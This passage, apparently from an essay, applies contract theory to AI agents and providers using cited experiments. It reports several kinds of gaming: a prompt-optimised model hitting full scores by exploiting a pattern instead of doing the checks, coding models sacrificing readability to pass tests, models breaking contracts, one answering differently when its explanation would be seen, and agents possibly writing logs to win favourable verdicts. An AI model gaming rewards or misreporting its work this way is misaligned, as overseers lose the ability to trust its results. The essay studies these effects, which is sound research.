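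When the contract is the reward used in training, the risk-aversion term *r* drops out of the formula, because training procedures usually raise the average score and nobody has to compensate a system for uncertainty in its score. Noise still does harm, but it does so by increasing the data developers need to find out which behaviour scores well, rather than by requiring compensation for risk.

One could instead try to measure an AI system's own attitude to risk. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports 25,920 queries to four models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In the post's example, one sales lead has an 80 percent chance of a $300 job and another has a 20 percent chance of a $1,400 job. A model recommends calling the safer lead first, but when asked in a separate session what each lead is worth, it puts the higher price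 on the riskier one. The riskier lead is worth more on average, $280 against $240, so the choice suggests risk aversion but the price does not. No single value of *r* fits both answers. Psychologists have known of the same reversal in people for half a century, and economists still use the formula for people, but a principal setting a bonus rate for a language model has no value of *r* to put into it.

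### Tasks that nobody measures

So far the agent has had one task. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents who divide their attention between several tasks, some of which the principal can measure better than others.

A programmer, for example, has to make her code pass a set of tests and keep it readable. She gives attention *t*₁ to the tests and *t*₂ to readability. She likes to be moderately busy, so her cost is (*t*₁ + *t*₂ − 1)²/2, which is zero when her total attention is 1. Her employer's benefit is 2√(*t*₁*t*₂), which is zero if she neglects either task. On a flat salary, she is content to give a total attention of 1 and split it evenly, as her employer asks, so the benefit is 1.

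Now the employer adds a bonus *b* for each unit of attention to the tests, because test results are easy to count. An hour spent on readability is as tiring as an hour spent on the tests but earns no bonus. So even a tiny bonus leads the programmer to move all her attention to the tests. Her total attention rises to 1 + *b*, but the benefit falls to zero. If the employer could measure both tasks and paid 1 per unit for each, the programmer would work a total of 2, and the benefit would be 2 at a cost of 1/2.

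The collapse is abrupt because an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. With other cost functions, attention shifts in the same direction but more gradually. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the right bonus for one task depends on how well the principal can measure the others, and that a flat salary can be best even if she measures one task perfectly. They also suggest splitting the job so that one person does the easily measured work and someone else does the rest.

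Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that badly specified rewards in AI training resemble incomplete contracts. Like the programmer, a coding model that developers reward only for passing tests will sacrifice readability if that helps it pass. The economists' remedy of weakening the incentive carries over only in part. The employer can pay a flat salary because the programmer does useful work without a bonus. A language model that has already learned to follow instructions can also do useful work without further rewards, so light training on the measured task may do less harm than heavy training. But a system that learns only from its reward does no useful work without one. The employer also withholds the bonus because he knows that readability matters, whereas a designer who has forgotten to include something in the reward has no reason to weaken it.

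*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) shows that AI agents can achieve a rewarded result while doing almost none of the work that was supposed to produce it. In its experiment, two agents each face a list of options, one of them secretly unsafe. Each agent can look up the other's unsafe option and post a warning. The score mainly rewards good final choices and subtracts a penalty for lookups. After Malenfant used a procedure that rewrites a model's instructions to raise this score, the team success of the model Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while its lookup rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. The unsafe option had always been the one that looked most attractive, and the new instructions exploited this pattern. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant broke the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

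### Limits instead of payments

A principal can also restrict the agent's choices instead of using payments. Holmström began the study of this kind of delegation in the 1970s. It resembles everyday use of AI systems more than bonuses do, since people set spending limits and decide which files a system may open.

Suppose an AI system books business trips for an employer. The right budget for a trip is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100, and only the system learns that value, while it searches. Because its developers trained it to please travellers, the system always favours a budget 20 above the right one. The employer's loss is the square of the difference between the actual budget and the right one. If she lets the system choose, the loss is always 20² = 400. If she fixes every budget at 50, the average loss is about 833, because she makes no use of the system's information.

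A cap of 80 reduces the average loss to about 293. The best cap equals the average right budget for the trips on which it binds. A cap of 80 meets this condition because it binds whenever the right budget is above 60, and the values from 60 to 100 average 80. No other set of permitted budgets does better in this example. In general, the best cap is 100 minus the system's bias. Once the bias reaches 50, the cap binds on every trip, and she does no better by delegating than by choosing the budget herself.

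This model requires much less of an AI system than a bonus does, since the system doesn't have to want money and software can enforce the limit. Restrictions also help against actions that nobody foresaw if the principal lists what the system may do, because a list of forbidden actions would leave out whatever she failed to imagine. However, even permitted actions can have unforeseen uses. The best cap also depends on the size and direction of the system's bias, which an employer who has watched it book a few hundred trips can estimate for ordinary trips, but not for a situation that has never come up.

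### Paying a provider who chooses the model

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation*, applied the hidden-action model to the market for language models. In their example, a healthcare provider buys medical summaries at a fixed price per token, a small unit of text that models process and generate. The seller can send some of the work to a cheaper model, and the buyer will attribute a poor summary to chance. Saig and colleagues recommend paying for performance instead.

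Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, add a second hidden choice. Their agent picks a model and also decides how many tokens it may spend on each question. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens *x*, quickly at first and then more slowly:

accuracy = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

Here *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and *k* is how quickly accuracy approaches *M* as the agent adds tokens. Each token costs the agent *c*, and the principal pays the agent a share α of the value of the output. The agent stops adding tokens when the next one would cost more than the agent's share of the value it adds. If α is below τ = *c*/(*Mk*), the agent uses no tokens. Above that threshold, the agent uses enough tokens to reach an accuracy of *M*(1 − τ/α).

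When the agent can choose between a cheap and a strong model, the cheap one usually becomes worthwhile at a smaller share of the value. As the share grows, the agent's payoff from the strong model eventually rises faster, because that model can reach a higher accuracy. At some threshold the strong model's payoff overtakes the cheap model's, and the agent switches all at once. If the strong model is the one that becomes worthwhile at the smaller share, it is better throughout and the agent never switches. The agent also never switches if the threshold is above 1, since the principal cannot pay more than the whole value.

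For a given model, the principal's best share is √τ. But the share also determines which model she gets, so she has to compare the best share for the cheap model with the smallest share that brings about a switch to the strong one. Sreenivas and Larson give figures for two small Llama models on mathematics problems. The cheap model can reach an accuracy of 50 percent and the strong one 82 percent, but the strong one costs four times as much per token. The models also use some tokens before they solve anything, which raises the share needed for the switch. If the principal settles for the cheap model, she should pay a share of about 0.14, and she keeps a value of about 37. At the switch, which comes at a share of 0.367, accuracy jumps from about 47 to about 70 percent and she keeps about 45. She therefore does best to offer 0.367.

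Sreenivas and Larson tested the threshold with a learning algorithm as the agent. In each of 2,000 rounds, the algorithm received a random share, chose a model and a number of tokens, and saw its profit on 16 questions. They used six pairs of models on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and those six plus two more on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The table gives the share at which the theory predicts the agent will switch to the strong model and the share at which the algorithm learned to switch.

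| Cheap and strong model | MATH, theory | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, theory | MMLU-Pro, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and DeepSeek 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma E2B and Gemma E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B and Gemma E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 | 0.520 | 0.592 |
| Llama 1B and DeepSeek 1.5B | always cheap | always cheap | always cheap | always cheap |
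| DeepSeek 1.5B and Gemma E4B | always strong | always strong | 0.410 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and Gemma E2B | not tested | not tested | 0.280 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and Llama 3B | not tested | not tested | always strong | always strong |

Every learned threshold was within 16 percent of the theoretical value, and the algorithm never switched where the theory predicts no switch. A second algorithm, acting as the principal, tried 21 different shares against the trained agent and also settled near the predicted share.

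The agreement is good, but it is partly a result of the experiment's design. Sreenivas and Larson chose the strong model's price for each pairing, in most cases so that there would be a switch, and they gave the agent's algorithm the mathematical form of the solution. The algorithm also only maximises profit. The experiment confirms that the accuracy curves of real models have roughly the assumed shape and that a profit-maximiser can find the optimum by trial and error. It doesn't show whether a company would behave this way.

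When Sreenivas and Larson put larger language models in charge and told them to maximise profit, the models' choices fit the theory less closely. All three models picked the strong model more often as the share rose, and nearly always above the threshold. But two also picked it too often below the threshold, and all three spent fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

Paying the provider a share of the output may also fail if the customer can leave at any time. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, consider a customer who pays for each success and stops after the first one. The provider then gets exactly one payment whichever model it runs, so it wants the model with the lowest cost per success. In agent benchmark data they cite, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds 61 percent of the time at a cost of 27.03 per attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds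 50 percent of the time at 8.05. A success therefore costs about 44 with Opus and 16 with Sonnet, and raising the payment per success doesn't narrow that gap.

Velasevic and colleagues base the payment on the whole record. In the repair example, a success is twice as likely with the best model as with the cheap one, and a failure is a third as likely. Each success therefore doubles the odds that the provider used the best model, and each failure divides them by three. A success on the first attempt is good evidence that the provider used the best model, but a success after three failures is evidence that it used the cheap one. The researchers prove that the contract with the smallest maximum payment is based on such a running likelihood ratio, and that it gives the provider a reason to use the best model no matter when the customer decides to stop. The customer needs a larger budget if the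 best model costs more or is harder to tell apart from the cheap one.

### Language models as principals and agents

The early experiments offered the models no pay. In the shopping task from Phelps and Ranson's *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to act in a customer's best interests but also represent the oil company Shell. The customer wanted an electric car. GPT-3.5 almost always bought the electric car when the prompt promised to keep its explanation from Shell, but bought the petrol car in 62 to 77 percent of trials when Shell would see the explanation. GPT-4 nearly always bought the petrol car. The experiment tests little of the theory because it has two principals and no contract.

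Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025), in *The AI agent's dilemma*, had language models play both principal and agent in a game with hidden effort. As Malenfant summarises it, the models acting as principal could choose an enforceable incentive contract, a contract based on trust, or the promise of a voluntary bonus. They favoured the enforceable contract over arrangements based on trust, and their behaviour moved closer to the equilibrium when they deliberated longer. In an experiment by Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2007) with the same three kinds of contract, human principals mostly promised a voluntary bonus, which worked well because enough of the players were fair-minded. In this respect, the textbook model may describe language models better than it describes people.

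Other results also suggest that models that reason at length come closer to the textbook agent. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated too much in standard economic games and paid little attention to incentives, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, was closer to maximising its payoff. *Talking terms* (Kirshner, Pan and Wu) found that language models were keener than humans to reach an agreement in negotiations between a supplier and a retailer. The supplier also did better when the researchers deceived the models into believing its costs were higher, so hidden information can be exploited against AI negotiators as it can against people.

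The most precise test of how models respond to incentives is a version of Malenfant's game in which scripted partners replace the second AI agent. The model can answer an easy question and earn 0.35, or look up the fact its partner needs at a cost *k* and receive a share α of what the team gains. It should look up the fact if α is greater than 0.35 + *k*. Malenfant varied the share and the cost over 3,015 decisions per model. GPT-5.6 Sol switched on average within 0.013 of the predicted threshold, Claude Opus 4.8 within 0.030 and Nemotron-3 Ultra within 0.024. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked up the fact when the share was slightly below the threshold, and always did when it was slightly above.

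Claude Fable 5 did not follow the prediction. It looked up the fact in 97.9 percent of the cases where doing so was a net loss for it, although it had worked out the payoffs correctly every time. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same in 46.3 percent of such cases, despite its sharp change of behaviour near the boundary. In their written reasons, these models sometimes acknowledged the loss and put protecting the partner first. Protecting the partner is welcome behaviour in an assistant, but no bonus formula predicts it. The payoffs were also only numbers in a prompt, so the models that did follow them may have been carrying out an instruction rather than responding to an incentive.

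A similar doubt applies to the experiments in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). Language models negotiated a catering contract in ordinary English and then carried it out over several weeks of simulated business, with nobody to enforce it. They broke the contract against a cooperative partner in 16 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the model, and did so even when the contract was easy to keep. When the prompt either told them not to or described institutional incentives against it, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. If a plain instruction works about as well as an incentive, a principal may not need the incentive, but she is then relying on the model's obedience, which contract theory does not assume.

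### The five tests

The single principal-agent model correctly represents the parties and the links between them when one customer buys a separate job from one company. It fits less well when the company runs the same AI model for thousands of customers, because the service one customer gets then depends on what the others pay for. The principal-agent model's assumptions hold reasonably well when the company is the agent. When an AI system is the agent, they hold for some current AI models and fail for others, depending on how developers trained them rather than how capable they are.

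An equilibrium exists in all the examples above, but in the model with noise this depends on considering only contracts that pay a fixed share. James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that if the principal can choose any contract and the noise follows a bell curve, she can get as close as she likes to the result she would get if she saw the effort. She does this by threatening an enormous penalty for extremely bad and rare outcomes. A contract with a larger and rarer penalty is always slightly better, so no contract is best. Limits on what the agent can lose remove this problem, and real companies have such limits.

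The predictions are unusually definite. The repair example gives an exact bonus of 25, and the provider model gives a specific share at which behaviour should change. If the company still runs the cheap model at a bonus of 40, something in the principal-agent model is wrong. But the predictions are only as accurate as the principal's estimates of costs and probabilities, and a customer rarely knows what it costs a company to run its models.

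The theory is more developed than the evidence for it. Learning algorithms behave as the theory predicts, and so do some language models when a prompt states their payoffs, but none of these experiments compares a commercial provider's work when it is paid under two different contracts. A large customer could run that test on its ordinary orders.

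## One human and several AIs: team production and its rivals

A shop owner has four AI agents rebuild her online shop, and a different company runs each of them. A company can spend 10 on computing power to make its agent do a thorough job, which adds 30 to the shop's profit. The owner sees the total profit but can't tell which agents did thorough work. If all four companies spend the 10, profit rises by 120 at a total cost of 40, which leaves a surplus of 80.

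Now suppose the four companies own the shop themselves and divide the profit equally. A company that spends 10 gets back a quarter of 30, which is 7.5. So none of them spends anything, and they lose the whole 80. Economists call this free riding, and it is the central problem of team production.

### Why sharing everything weakens effort

Holmström (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that no sharing rule, equal or unequal, makes efficient effort an equilibrium if the team divides its whole output among its members and each member can vary its effort continuously.

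The example shows why, although each company in it can only work or not work. If all four companies work and then one stops, profit falls from 120 to 90. Nobody knows who stopped, so the sharing rule has to cut every company's payment by at least 10, or a company would gain by stopping. Those cuts would total at least 40, but the companies always share exactly the profit there is, so together they lose only 30. For the same reason, neither unequal shares nor fines that the companies pay to one another can get all four to work.

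In the theorem, output *x* depends on everyone's effort, agent *i* receives *s*ᵢ(*x*), and the payments always add up to *x*. Effort is efficient when one more unit of it costs the agent as much as it adds to output, but the agent stops when one more unit costs as much as it adds to the agent's own pay. These levels of effort are the same only if each agent's pay rises by 1 whenever output rises by 1. With *n* agents, total pay would then have to rise by *n*, but it can rise only by 1.

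Border (2004), in lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, points out that this short proof covers only smooth sharing rules, and a team might prefer a rule under which pay jumps at some level of output. He covers those rules with the counting argument from the example. Near the efficient point, an agent that reduces output slightly by slackening saves about that amount in effort. To deter this, everyone's pay must fall by at least as much, so total pay must fall about *n* times as far as output.

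If effort comes in discrete amounts, a team can sometimes still get its members to work. Three companies with equal shares would each get back exactly the 10 they spent, which is just enough to make them willing. The team of four can keep most of its surplus by giving three members a third each and the fourth nothing, so that three work and the surplus is 60. Choosing between a cheap and an expensive model is a discrete choice of this kind. Thinking time is closer to the continuous case, because a company can trim it a little at a time.

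### A principal who keeps part of the output

The theorem is about partnerships. In most delegation to AI, a human keeps the output and pays the agents out of it, so the payments don't have to add up to its full value. Holmström saw this as a new role for the principal, who is useful to the team because she can take the money when output falls short. He suggested that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers therefore have an advantage over partnerships.

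Suppose the shop owner promises each company 11 if profit rises by the full 120, and nothing otherwise. If the other three work, a company earns 11 − 10 = 1 by working and nothing by stopping, so all four working is an equilibrium. The owner pays 44 and keeps 76, and none of the surplus is lost.

This arrangement has two weaknesses. The first is that the owner earns more when the agents fall slightly short. If one agent falls short, profit rises by only 90, but she owes no bonuses and keeps all of it. She could secretly pay one company 2 to hold back and end up with 88 instead of 76. The companies would have to trust her not to do this, or be able to prove it in court.

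The second weakness is that there is also an equilibrium in which no company works. A company that works alone spends 10 and can't bring the total to 120, so it gets nothing back. Each company will work only if it is at least 91 percent sure that all three others will.

Neither the theorem nor these weaknesses carry over to reward in training, because a score, unlike money, doesn't have to be divided among the agents. A developer who trains four agents together can credit each with the full 30 that its work adds, which efficient effort requires and a partnership can't afford. Each agent's score still varies with what the other three do, and this noise means that training needs more data.

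### The price of ruling out the bad equilibrium

In *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter (2004) asked what a principal must pay to get everyone to work in every equilibrium. In his model, each agent has one task, and the project succeeds only if all the tasks do. An agent is certain to complete its task if it works, and still completes it with some probability if it idles. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded.

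Suppose three agents each have an effort cost of 1, and an idle agent's task still has a 1/2 chance of succeeding. If the other two work, an agent who works raises the chance of joint success from 1/2 to 1, so a bonus of 2 is just enough to cover the effort cost. The three bonuses total 6. But if the other two idle, working raises the chance only from 1/8 to 1/4. The bonus then adds only 1/4 to the agent's expected pay, which is less than the effort cost, so all three idling is also an equilibrium.

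To exclude it, the principal must make one agent willing to work whatever the others do, which takes a bonus of 8. The second agent knows the first will work, so it needs only 4, and the third knows both will work, so it needs only 2. The bonuses total 14, or strictly a little more so that no agent is indifferent. Of that total, 8 only buys certainty about the outcome.

The highest bonus is four times the lowest, even though the agents are identical. Winter's lecture slides (2024), also called *Incentives and Discrimination*, give a case in which the agents' costs differ only in the fifth decimal place and the bonuses are still about 8, 4 and 2. The bonuses are unequal because each agent's effort is worth more when the others work too, not because of merit. If the tasks were substitutes, so that one agent's effort mattered most when the others idled, equal bonuses could be enough.

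Several changes to the arrangement reduce what the principal must pay. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) let her make offers privately, so each agent knows its own bonus but not whether it ranks first, second or third. She can then give identical agents the same bonus, set for an agent that considers every rank equally likely. She saves money because each agent is more confident that the others will work. But this works only if the agents can't prove to one another what they have been offered, and AI agents that share a workspace could probably prove it easily.

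The slides also note that having the agents move in sequence is cheaper. If each agent can see whether the earlier ones worked, an agent that idles knows that everyone after it will idle too, so it loses more by idling. A single agent that performs all three tasks has no other agents to wait for. The table applies these results to the three-task project.

| Arrangement | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|
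| All three working is one equilibrium among others | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| All three working is the only equilibrium, public offers | 8, 4, 2 | 14 |
| The same, private offers | 3.4 each | 10.3 |
| The agents work in turn and see what came before | 1.1, 1.3, 2 | 4.5 |
| One agent performs all three tasks | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The last two rows matter for AI. Many systems of AI agents are pipelines in which each agent receives the previous one's work. The cheap fourth row applies if an agent can judge the quality of the work it receives. The fifth row applies if one company runs all three agents and collects all the pay.

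No bonus for reaching 120, however large, can rule out the bad equilibrium in the shop, because a company that works alone never reaches the target. The owner has to pay for smaller increases as well. She can promise one company slightly more than 10 for every 30 of extra profit, the next slightly more than 10 for every 30 after the first 30, and so on. All four are then certain to work, and she pays them about 40, 30, 20 and 10, which leaves her about 20 instead of 76. If she offered all four the first company's terms, she would owe about 160, more than the agents' work brings in.

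Whether the principal should pay for certainty depends on how likely the agents are to end up in the bad equilibrium and whether they are as selfish as the theory assumes.

### Whether AI agents free-ride

Malenfant built the look-up game described in the previous section to test Holmström's model. The free-rider problem arises below the predicted boundary, where an AI model's share of the team's gain is less than 0.35 plus the cost *k*. There, the look-up still benefits the team but not the AI model that bears its cost.

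When the partner was a script that always did its part, three of the five models tested switched close to the boundary. The other two looked up the fact in most cases even when they received no share of the team's gain, so they had no switching point. The last column of the table comes from a different experiment, in which a second copy of the same model replaced the script, *k* was 0.10, and the two copies shared the team's gain equally.

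| Model | Share at which it switched when *k* was 0.10 (prediction 0.45) | Average error | Looked up at a private loss | Looked up when paired with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.438 | 0.013 | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.474 | 0.024 | 0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.421 | 0.030 | 46.3% | 90% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | none | none | 70.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | none | none | 97.9% | 26.7% |

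Each of the five models answered at least 99.7 percent of the questions about the payoffs correctly, so those that helped at a loss had not misunderstood the payoffs.

Opus helped more often when helping reduced its own payoff more. It looked up the fact in 14.8 percent of cases just below the boundary, but in 46.3 percent of all the cases below it. This doesn't fit the simple repair of assuming that such a model cares somewhat about its partner. An agent that gave its partner's payoff a fixed weight, smaller than the weight on its own, would help less often as its own loss grew. Opus seems to have followed the payoffs when little was at stake and to have overridden them when the conflict was large.

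Fable almost always helped the scripted partner, but when paired with a copy of itself, it mostly answered its own easy question. In the scripted version, Fable is told outright that the partner will make an unsafe choice without help, which may be why it helped. Malformed answers also lowered some of the figures in the last column. Only about half of Fable's runs in that experiment followed the required format, and slightly fewer of Muse's did.

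The paired experiment also tests how models choose between two equilibria. If both models look things up, each earns 0.55. If neither does, each earns 0.35. A model that looks things up alone loses 0.10, so a selfish model should do so only if it is at least 90 percent sure that its partner will too. Malenfant proves that nobody looking anything up is always an equilibrium of this game. Sol and Opus still usually reached the better equilibrium, even though nobody paid extra to rule out the worse one.

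The two models diverged in larger groups. With ten agents, Opus looked up the fact only 14.7 percent of the time, and the team never succeeded. Sol still looked it up 96 percent of the time, and the team succeeded in 68.9 percent of runs. At Sol's rate, the chance that all nine partners do their part is about 69 percent, well short of the 90 percent a selfish agent would need to justify looking up the fact. A selfish agent that knew this would have stopped, so a selfish equilibrium can't explain Sol's cooperation.

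Sol also kept cooperating when the cost of looking up rose. Above a cost of 0.15, each agent gains by leaving the work to its partner, but below 0.30 both are still better off if both look up. Sol looked up 70 percent of the time at a cost of 0.30 and only 4.4 percent at 0.40, as if it were choosing what was best for the pair. But in the scripted test, where the prompt directed it towards its own payoff, Sol never helped at a loss to itself.

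Self-interest is therefore a poor general assumption about AI systems, because whether they act on it depends on the model and on how the task describes the payoffs. This mostly helps the shop owner, since an agent that counts the whole 30 as a reason to work needs no bonus, and the free-rider problem disappears. But she can't tell from the price of effort which kind of agent she has, and a team that worked well with two members may fail with ten.

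It is also unclear when helpful models would stop helping. In the scripted test, a look-up was worth 1 to the team and cost at most 0.75, so helping was never wasteful. All of this concerns the AI systems rather than the companies that run them, and a company can still save money by giving a public-spirited model less time to think.

### When one agent's deal affects another

Models of team production assume that the principal can't see who did what. In Segal's model, the principal sees each agent's action and pays for it directly. The problem there is that one agent's deal affects the others.

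For example, a retailer invites two AI companies to connect their shopping assistants to its store. Each connection is worth 4 to the retailer and costs the company 6 to build. If only one assistant has a connection, it takes customers worth 5 from the other. If we count only the retailer and the two companies, the efficient outcome is to build nothing.

The retailer offers each company slightly more than 1. At exactly 1, a company that accepts would break even if its rival refuses, because it gets 1, spends 6 and wins customers worth 5. If the rival accepts, the company would lose 5 whether it accepts or refuses. The small amount above 1 therefore makes accepting the better choice in both cases. Both companies build the connection, no customers move, and each company is about 5 worse off. The retailer gains about 8 − 2 = 6, so the three together lose 4.

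Segal shows that this happens because the principal maximises the total surplus minus what the agents would get by refusing, rather than the total surplus itself. Here the surplus is −4 and each company would get −5 by refusing, so the retailer's gain is −4 + 10 = 6. The principal tends to make too many deals when a deal harms those who stay out, as it does here, and too few when it benefits them. If a deal doesn't affect those who stay out, and she can commit to public offers, the result is efficient.

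The retailer could do even better by making its treatment of each company depend on what the other does. It could charge each company 5 for a promise to connect neither, and threaten to connect only the rival of any company that refuses to pay. Both would pay, nobody would build anything, and the retailer would collect 10. The outcome is efficient, but the scheme is close to extortion. Segal finds that such schemes become unreliable when there are many agents and a little noise, because a single agent's answer then hardly affects the outcome.

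Segal's model fits best when the agents are companies with other business to protect. It is less useful for a programmer running several coding agents. An agent that she leaves switched off gets nothing regardless of what the others do, so the condition for efficiency holds. She may still need to stop the agents from overwriting one another's files, but that is a coordination problem rather than an incentive problem.

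The two models also differ on whether private offers help the principal. In Halac and colleagues' version of team production, she can commit in advance to how she will set the offers, and keeping them private saves her money. In Segal's model she can't commit, so each agent has to worry about what she is offering the others, and private offers never leave her better off than public ones.

Some principals ask several AI systems for a complete solution, instead of dividing the work among them, and keep the one they like best. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) studies this arrangement without payments. Each agent has a few possible solutions, proposes some of them and benefits only if the principal picks one of its own. Suppose one system has drafts worth 90 and 60 to her and would rather she chose the 60, while a second system's best draft is worth 70. If the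 first system knows about the 70, it has to propose the 90, because the 60 would lose. In general, when the agents know one another's solutions, she can get a solution at least as good as the second-best agent's best one.

This protection is weak if one agent is far better than the rest, since that agent only needs to beat a poor rival. It can fail altogether if the agents can't observe what the others have found. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct cases where every agent proposes its worst solution, either because the agents are unequal or because their preferences conflict with the principal's. The model also requires systems that try to get picked. But it needs no bonus or measure of effort, so it suits tasks where checking a finished answer is easy.

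### Whether logs separate the contributions

AI agents usually leave a record of every step they take, which a manager doesn't have for human employees. If that record showed the shop owner which agents had added their 30, she wouldn't need the theory of teams. She could pay each company slightly more than 10 for its own contribution. Each would then do best by working, whatever the others did, and she would keep almost 80. The problem would reduce to four single/single delegations. In the project with three tasks, she could pay 2 for each completed task and spend 6 instead of 14.

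*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for explaining failures in systems of AI agents, assumes a record of this kind. Each entry lists a step's input, its output and the agent that took the step. The agent responsible for a failure is the one that acted at the step where the failure arose, so finding that step also identifies the agent.

Finding the step is harder. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) says that this is often subtle and takes people considerable effort. The paper therefore tests having language models read the logs all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly narrowing the search to one half. A principal who pays according to a model's verdict needs it to be right often enough, and she also has to worry that the agents will learn to write logs that get favorable verdicts.

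Even a perfect verdict about a failure doesn't measure effort, because a log records what an agent did, and free riding is mostly a matter of what it didn't do. If an agent could have checked a colleague's figures but never considered doing so, the log will have no entry for it. The log of a company's agent may also omit which model produced each answer, which is what the company would want to hide.

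Rerunning an AI agent's work with one thing changed is a better method than reading. Malenfant uses this method in a procedure for improving models' instructions. The procedure replays an episode with and without the look-up, and gives the look-up credit only if the result is better with it, after subtracting its cost. Muse had earlier learned a shortcut that failed as soon as the pattern behind it changed. With the new procedure, it succeeded in every run, whatever the pattern. Opus also succeeded every time, but its new instructions had taught it to look things up because that earned credit, and it kept doing so in a version of the game where this never improved the result.

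When tasks depend on one another, the contributions measured by replay can also add up to more than the project is worth. In the three-task project, taking away any one agent's effort halves the chance of success, so each of the three agents can claim half the project's value, for a total of 150%. A principal can use replay to decide who has earned a fixed bonus, but not to divide the proceeds.

Often the human won't want to inspect each AI's contribution. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe Gas Town, Steve Yegge's framework for running many coding agents, whose users don't intend to review the result line by line. They also present a model of production in which a human checks only the last step in a chain of AI steps, and the saving on checks is a reason to lengthen the chain. A longer chain hides more of the individual contributions. The human can therefore choose team production, and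 this is sensible if checking every step would cost more than the free riding it prevents.

So logs will probably let the human contract with each AI separately in some of these cases, especially when the parts of the work can be tested separately, as pieces of a program often can. Logs will help less when the value of the work depends on how the parts fit together.

### How the models do on the five tests

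The parties and the links between them match the team production model when several companies supply agents to one customer and she sees only the joint result. They don't match if a single company runs all the agents or a lead agent directs the others. If the customer can see the individual contributions, Segal's model is the right one when the deals affect one another. Otherwise, the arrangement should be modeled as a set of separate contracts.

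Holmström's theorem assumes that the team shares everything it produces, which is seldom true when a human is in charge. Assuming that agents are selfish is reasonable for companies, but it described only two of the five AI systems well in Malenfant's test with scripted partners, and those two did not act selfishly when paired with copies of themselves. Wrongly assuming selfishness does little harm, since a principal who expects selfish agents and gets helpful ones only overpays.

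An equilibrium exists in all the examples with public offers. With private offers, Segal can guarantee one only under additional conditions.

The theory's weak point is its predictions. Under the bonus of 11, the theory is consistent with all four companies working and with none working, so an owner who sees either outcome learns little about whether the theory is right. Winter's bonuses make the prediction definite, but only by changing the contract, at a price few customers would pay. A customer who uses an ordinary bonus is relying on what the agents expect of one another, which the theory doesn't determine.

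The evidence is better than for many economic models of AI, because Malenfant varied the shares and costs and measured where behaviour changed. But the close agreement with the theory comes from scripted partners, and the experiments with real partners contradict simple self-interest. None of these experiments compares bonuses of 2, 2 and 2 with bonuses of 8, 4 and 2. Running that comparison with AI agents would be cheap and would show whether the bad equilibrium is a practical danger or mainly theoretical.

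## Several humans and one AI: common agency

Two research groups want to use the same AI system on the same night. The whole night would be worth 8 to the first group and 7 to the second. They could also split it. Each group values the half that suits its work at 6 and the other half at 1, and the two groups prefer different halves. The company that runs the system doesn't mind who uses it and will choose whichever arrangement pays it the most.

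In common agency, one agent's action affects several principals, who usually want different things and each try to influence the agent separately (Bernheim and Whinston, *Common Agency*, 1986). If the principals decide together, a model with one principal and one agent is enough. Shareholders often disagree about what their company should do, but they have a procedure for setting the manager's pay, so Bernheim and Whinston would treat them as one principal. A family that agrees beforehand on what to ask of its AI system would also count as one principal.

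### Accepting all the offers or only some

Bernheim and Whinston originally distinguished two forms of common agency by how the agent came to have several principals. Agency is delegated if the principals choose to hire the same agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through the same broker. It is intrinsic if the agent's position already lets it make a decision that affects the principals, as when a firm owes taxes to both a state and the federal government.

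Later economists distinguish intrinsic from delegated common agency by which contracts the agent can refuse. In Martimort and Stole (2003), *Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria*, an agent under intrinsic common agency must accept all the contracts or none, whereas under delegated common agency it can also accept only some. An AI company with many customers is in the delegated case, because it can drop one and keep the others. An AI system that a team has installed for all its members is closer to the intrinsic case, because it can't refuse to serve just one of them. An agent that can leave one principal and still work for another has a better alternative, so the principals may have to let it keep more of the money.

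### Two equilibria for one night

The story of the two research groups is invented, but their payoffs come from an example in Prat and Rustichini. Each group offers the company a payment for each way of using the night, and the company picks the use with the highest total payment.

| Use of the night | Worth to first group | Worth to second group | Offers in the wasteful equilibrium | Offers in the efficient equilibrium |
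|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for the first group | 8 | 0 | 7 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Split, each with its preferred half | 6 | 6 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| All for the second group | 0 | 7 | 0 and 7 | 0 and 3 |
| Split, each with the other half | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

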